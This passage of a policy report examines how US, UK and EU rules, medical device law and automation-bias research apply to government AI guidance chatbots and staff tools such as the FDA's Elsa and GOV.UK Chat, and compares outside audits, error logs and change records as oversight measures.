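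An official who did not help develop the tool must review the impact assessment, and the person who accepts the risk must sign it. But the reviewer works for the same agency, and the practices include neither an outside audit nor a maximum error rate. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. The officer can also waive a practice that would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations, and the agency must publish a summary of each waiver.

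Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the tool. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes mixed results. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and took four others out of deployment. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact, which removed the requirements. It also issued one of the few waivers on record, which waived independent review for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned.

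HHS had promised in its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) to meet the deadline or stop using any tool that missed it. When FedScoop checked shortly afterwards, HHS had not posted an updated inventory or answered questions, so outsiders could not tell whether it had kept the promise.

### Whether a guidance chatbot counts as high-impact

Whether an agency's chatbot is high-impact under OMB's memorandum depends on whose decisions count. A parent may rely entirely on a chatbot when deciding whether to send a child with measles to school, and that decision affects health. The memorandum's definition of high-impact refers to "decisions or actions" without specifying who makes them, so it could cover the parent's decision. But the separate list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact refers to "an agency decision or action". An agency can therefore argue that its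 chatbot only provides information and that the parent makes the decision.

Agencies will probably prefer the second reading, because it exempts them from the minimum practices. That reading is a poor fit for public chatbots, since people act on the answers without an official reviewing them first. The memorandum's account of risk supports the broader reading, because it includes AI that "merely informs" a decision and AI that silently declines to act.

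America.gov would more clearly count as high-impact under federal AI policy if it starts taking applications for services in 2027, as the government plans, because the ability to apply for critical federal services is on the policy's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. A staff tool such as the FDA's Elsa could also qualify if reviewers based a drug decision mainly on its summary. Human oversight does not by itself exempt a tool.

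Under the earlier categories, HHS listed the FDA's policy bot, which links staff to published guidance, as neither rights- nor safety-impacting. But according to the bot's inventory entry, colleagues can review only "limited documentation" of its performance and intended use. The bot could still mislead staff if it often returned outdated policies.

HHS gave the new "high-impact" label to two of the nearly 450 AI uses in its 2025 inventory, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* Neither was a guidance tool. The share was 23% at the Department of Homeland Security and 59% at Veterans Affairs. HHS presumed another 13 uses were high-impact, then decided they were not. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, questioned whether the department was using the phrase "a principal basis" to avoid safeguards and complained that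 its justifications were only two sentences long.

The low count may be correct, because many of HHS's uses may be routine office work, but the inventory gives outsiders little to check. FedScoop's *HHS's reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff 'shortage'* found many blank fields and no identifying codes to match entries with the previous year's. The inventory also omitted a public use of AI on RealFood.gov, an HHS site that directs people with health questions to Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. The GSA, which runs America.gov, did not sort its 2026 inventory by risk.

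These gaps matter more as the number of tools grows. HHS listed seven chatbot-related uses in 2023 and more than two dozen in 2024, according to Government Executive (2025).

### Truthfulness as a contract term

A second memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), applies to all language models that agencies buy, whether or not the use is high-impact. Since 11 December 2025, agencies have had to include terms on two principles in new solicitations and orders. A model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It must also be politically neutral, and its developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

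Suppliers have to provide an acceptable-use policy, model documentation, help for users and a way to submit complaints. An agency can also ask for bias tests, details of filters and the standing instructions that tell the model how to respond. The agency should make compliance a condition of payment, so that it can end the contract if a supplier refuses to fix a violation. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

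These terms could help with a model that states disputed claims as fact. They help much less with problems in the agency's own pages and settings, which the supplier does not control. Agencies must create a way for their own users to report violations, but the memorandum does not clearly give the public a similar way to report to the agency.

Lawfare criticises the policy for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts "a free pass". The first criticism is fair, because much of the evidence comes from the supplier's own tests. The second goes too far, because under the policy agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend them. However, "where practicable" still leaves room for delay.

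### Britain's public records and staged release

British policy relies more on publication. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government bodies must publish a record for each AI tool that interacts directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about people. The record gives the tool's purpose, data, models, risks and responsible official. Much of what the public knows about GOV.UK Chat's corpus and filters comes from its record.

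The standard is government policy, not a statute, and departments were slow to follow it. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025, almost a year after the government made the standard mandatory for departments. Each record also describes a tool at a single point in time. GOV.UK Chat's record dates from October 2025, five months before the tool's quiet release in the app, and it does not show users which settings produced a particular answer.

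The Government Digital Service released GOV.UK Chat under an approach called "Scan, Pilot, Scale". Each stage of testing reached more people than a laboratory test could, and the unadvertised release let the team observe ordinary use before the tool was publicised. Security specialists, including the government's AI Security Institute, also tested the tool's defences. This is a sensible way to limit early harm, but it would be stronger if the government published the result a tool must achieve before moving to the next stage.

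### What the EU requires of chatbots

The legal duty in the European Union's AI Act that applies most directly to guidance chatbots is modest. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that the duty applies whatever the system's risk class.

Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) list public-service chatbots among the systems whose users must be told they are interacting with AI. This duty does not cover search tools that retrieve information without generating or changing text. It also excludes tools that help a helpline adviser, because the caller talks to the adviser. A caller could therefore hear the same wrong answer as a chatbot user without being told that AI wrote it.

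The duty is meant to prevent people from relying too much on AI, but the experiment on general warnings suggests that a notice alone will not do this.

A stricter rule covers AI-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest, such as public health. The publisher must label the text as AI-written unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the reviewer must have relevant knowledge and at least check the facts. A spelling check or quick approval is not enough, and a substantive AI edit after sign-off cancels the exemption. The rule covers an official web page that a model drafted. It probably does not cover a chatbot's reply to one user, since the guidelines treat a news summary shown only to the person who asked for it as unpublished.

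An amending law, dated 27 July 2026 in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, postponed the heavier duties for high-risk systems. The dates below reflect that change and come from Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

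| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2026 | Chatbots identify themselves as AI, and publishers label some AI-written text |
| 2 December 2026 | Generative systems already on the market before August mark their output so that software can detect it |
| December 2027 | Most rules for high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
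| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems that public authorities use |

A tool that only explains benefit rules would usually not be classed as high-risk, but one that assesses whether a particular person qualifies could be. For now, a European agency can meet the chatbot duty with a tool that identifies itself as AI, even if its answers are wrong.

### When a guidance tool becomes a medical device

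Medical device law is stricter, because it can require evidence of safety and performance before release. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that supports or provides recommendations to patients or caregivers about disease meets the definition of a device. Software for health professionals escapes the definition only if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, laboratory signals or patterns such as a heart trace.
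- It works from medical information, which can include government recommendations.
- It supports the professional's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

The boundary for a measles tool would therefore look roughly like this:

| Use | Likely position in the US |
| --- | --- |
| A parent asks how long schools exclude children with measles | General information, so probably not a device |
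| A parent describes a fever and rash and asks what treatment to give | A device, if the tool is meant to answer such questions |
| A nurse asks for vaccination options and can check the guidance behind them | Not a device, if the tool meets all four conditions |
| A doctor needs an instruction within minutes | A device, because there is little time to check it |
| Anyone uploads a photograph of the rash for a diagnosis | A device |

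The FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some lower-risk software that counts as a device. It takes the same approach to professional tools that give a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate, provided they meet the other conditions. The FDA's guidance also shows why a corpus is hard to keep current, since the version issued on 29 January 2026 replaced one from 6 January.

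In Britain, too, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis, prevention or treatment, under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) generally applies the rules to symptom checkers that interpret a person's details, but not to software that only presents reference information. A disclaimer does not exempt software if the maker implies a medical purpose elsewhere. GOV.UK Chat can probably stay outside the rules by repeating published advice, but a version that judged whether a child was well enough for school could count as a device.

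Whether a chatbot qualifies as a medical device affects its oversight after release. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have generally had to report serious device incidents within 15 days. An agency whose chatbot is not a device has no equivalent duty, even if thousands of people use it for health questions.

### Advice from health and medicines agencies

The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models, which include the models behind most current chatbots, is more demanding than the EU's duty to disclose, but it does not bind governments. It recommends that independent third parties audit widely used health AI systems after release and publish the results, with separate results for groups such as older or disabled users. Readers could then see if a system gives one group poor answers, even when its average score is good.

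The World Health Organization's health chatbot, Sarah, shows why checks have to continue after release. It launched in April 2024, and Bloomberg found that it described an Alzheimer's drug as still in trials more than a year after the FDA had approved the drug. A test of general health knowledge could easily have missed that mistake.

The European Medicines Agency and the EU's national medicines regulators issued principles in September 2024 for staff who use language models. Under these principles, staff should protect confidential data, think critically, cross-check the output and know whom to consult about a problem. Their employers should define permitted uses, train staff and monitor risks. This is good advice for a tool like Elsa, but it makes safety depend heavily on people noticing errors.

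### Whether a human in the loop makes staff tools safe

Agencies often defend staff tools by saying that a person checks every output. This can help, because a trained reviewer can open a source, reject a bad draft and ask a colleague, which a worried parent may be unable to do. But it works only if reviewers notice errors in confidently worded answers.

Experiments give reasons to doubt that people reliably catch an automated aid's errors. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although other instruments showed it was wrong.

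Professionals also accept wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced readers chose the right category for 82% of scans when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. These results show that experience reduces the effect but does not remove it. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the study does not show whether the suggestions did more harm than good overall.

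A reviewer can often check a quotation by opening the source page, which isn't true of reading a scan, but checking still takes time. In July 2025 an FDA employee told CNN that the extra vigilance Elsa required wasted a lot of time. Athni likewise warns that correcting Elsa's errors could lengthen reviews instead of shortening them.

Suppose a reviewer needs 60 minutes to write a summary with 20 citations, while Elsa drafts it in 5. If each citation links to the right passage and takes 2 minutes to check, the work takes 45 minutes in total, 15 fewer than without the tool. If each takes 4 minutes because the link opens the first page of a long file, the work takes 85 minutes, 25 more than without the tool. A reviewer under pressure could then save time only by checking fewer citations.

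Staff cuts and lost practice could make checking worse. HHS dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 before rehiring some. Athni argues that reviewers who read less primary evidence may gradually lose their skill at spotting errors. No one has directly measured either effect on Elsa's accuracy.

An agency could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in practice drafts. If they catch 30 of 50, their true catch rate is probably between 46% and 72%. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, a tool that gets 5% of its claims wrong would still leave 2% wrong after review. Managers could compare that with the error rate of staff who work without the tool. The test costs little, and without it the agency would not know how well human review works.

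### The case for lighter oversight

While an official tool is being tested, people get their answers elsewhere. Ofcom figures cited by the Government Digital Service suggest that 54% of British adults use AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier, and that 75% of online adults at least sometimes read AI summaries of search results. If the official tool is more accurate than those sources, delaying its release also causes errors.

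Suppose 10,000 people a week would each ask one question of a tool that is right 88% of the time, and would otherwise ask a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. Delaying release by eight weeks for more testing would lead to 6,400 extra wrong answers. If the testing raises the tool's accuracy to 90%, it would prevent 200 wrong answers a week after release, so it would take 32 weeks to make up for the delay. Oversight also takes staff time that could go to improving the guidance, and a small agency may drop a useful project rather than complete the paperwork.

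OMB tells agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks", and HHS plans to drop burdensome directives that no higher authority requires. There is a good case for cutting forms that do not change anyone's decision.

The calculation is a weaker argument for skipping tests on dangerous topics, because it treats all errors as equal. If testers find during the eight weeks that the tool recommends a live vaccine to people with weakened immune systems, avoiding that error may justify the wait. The agency can also release answers on clinic hours while it tests the ones on vaccines. Much oversight need not delay release, because monitoring, error reports and audits take place afterwards.

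Oversight may also bring more people to the official tool. The Federation of American Scientists argues that risk assessments, inventories and ways to seek a remedy build trust in government AI. That is plausible, but people will probably notice whether a tool corrects its mistakes more than whether it is listed in an inventory. The worry that oversight will drive people to unsupervised chatbots is also somewhat weaker when an agency sends them there itself, as HHS did with RealFood.gov.

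### Outside audits, error logs and change records

Three proposals would let people outside an agency check more of its work.

| Proposal | What outsiders would learn | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside audit | How often answers are wrong, and whether the agency's own figure is reliable | Costly, and out of date after a major change |
| Public error log | Which mistakes the agency has confirmed, and who might be affected | Omits errors that nobody reports |
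| Published change record | When a page, model, instruction or filter changed, and why | Does not show whether the change improved the answers |

Outside audits are best for estimating an error rate, because the auditor can take a random sample and has less reason to grade leniently. The auditor needs access to logs and freedom to publish. Journalists and other outsiders can test a public chatbot without permission, but they cannot see which questions people ask most. New York's comptroller audited the city's chatbot long after reporters had exposed its errors. An audit would have been more useful while the city was deciding whether to keep the chatbot.

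An error log works faster. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed that the government report incidents in its own use of AI, and suggested extending the existing transparency records to include them. That would be fairly easy, because departments already have a place to publish. For the capital gains mistake, an entry could record the wrong answer, the number of people who received it, the dates and the correct rule.

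Agencies have a reason to keep their error logs short, since a long log looks like evidence of a bad tool. A service that searches hard for errors could appear worse than one that ignores them. Publishing the number of answers checked beside the number of errors found would make the comparison fairer. An auditor could also check whether a sample of complaints were recorded in the log.

Change records are probably the best place to start. They take little extra work, because developers normally keep an internal history. With these records, a reader of an audit could see whether the tool had changed since, and staff could trace a cluster of errors to an edited filter. The ACUS recommendations already include a public archive of updates, and OMB expects agencies to schedule new assessments after significant modifications to high-impact systems.

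Details that should stay private, such as the wording of a security filter or a question that reveals someone's illness, can go to the auditor alone.
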